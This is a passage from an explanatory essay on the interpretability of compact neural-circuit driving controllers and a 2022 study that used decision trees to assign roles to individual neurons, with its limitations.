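Even the small part of the network contains far more numbers than "19 neurons" suggests. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) tests a later version with 12 neurons in a middle layer, six "command" neurons and one steering neuron. The paper lists sizes of 444 and 1,833, which fit a network with 444 connections that uses four numbers for each connection and three for each neuron. By the same count, the original network, with 253 connections, would need about 1,070 numbers, 20 times as many as the fan network. The neurons also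 carry information from one moment to the next, so the same camera image can lead to different steering depending on what came before. Unlike with an ordinary tree, an auditor can't work out a decision from the current readings alone.

A later study, *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), partly supports the claim that individual neurons have recognisable roles. It compared this design with five other kinds of compact network on a pendulum, the half-cheetah runner and simulated driving. Two of the researchers, Hasani and Daniela Rus, had also worked on the original controller. For each neuron, the team fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from quantities people understand, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. A neuron with a clear role should need only a few short paths through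 its tree.

The design did best on most measures. In the half-cheetah task, its neurons needed an average of 3.9 paths each, compared with 5.6 to 6.0 for the other networks. One neuron followed the phases of the runner's stride, and another was most active when the runner was about to trip, so it could serve as a warning signal. But in the driving task, another type of network needed slightly fewer paths, 3.9 compared with 4.1.

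Wang and colleagues did not test whether people understood the networks better. They chose their measures because of the alien rule-set experiments, which gave mixed results on length. They also warn that even a small network can be hard to interpret when several neurons produce a behaviour together, which weakens the fourth step of Lipton's argument.

Wang and colleagues explained the neurons using decision trees, which can refer only to quantities the researchers chose in advance. They acknowledge that these quantities may not capture everything the network has learned. If a driving network reacted to shadows on the road and shadows were not among the chosen quantities, its neurons could appear to have clear roles even though the trees missed the fault.
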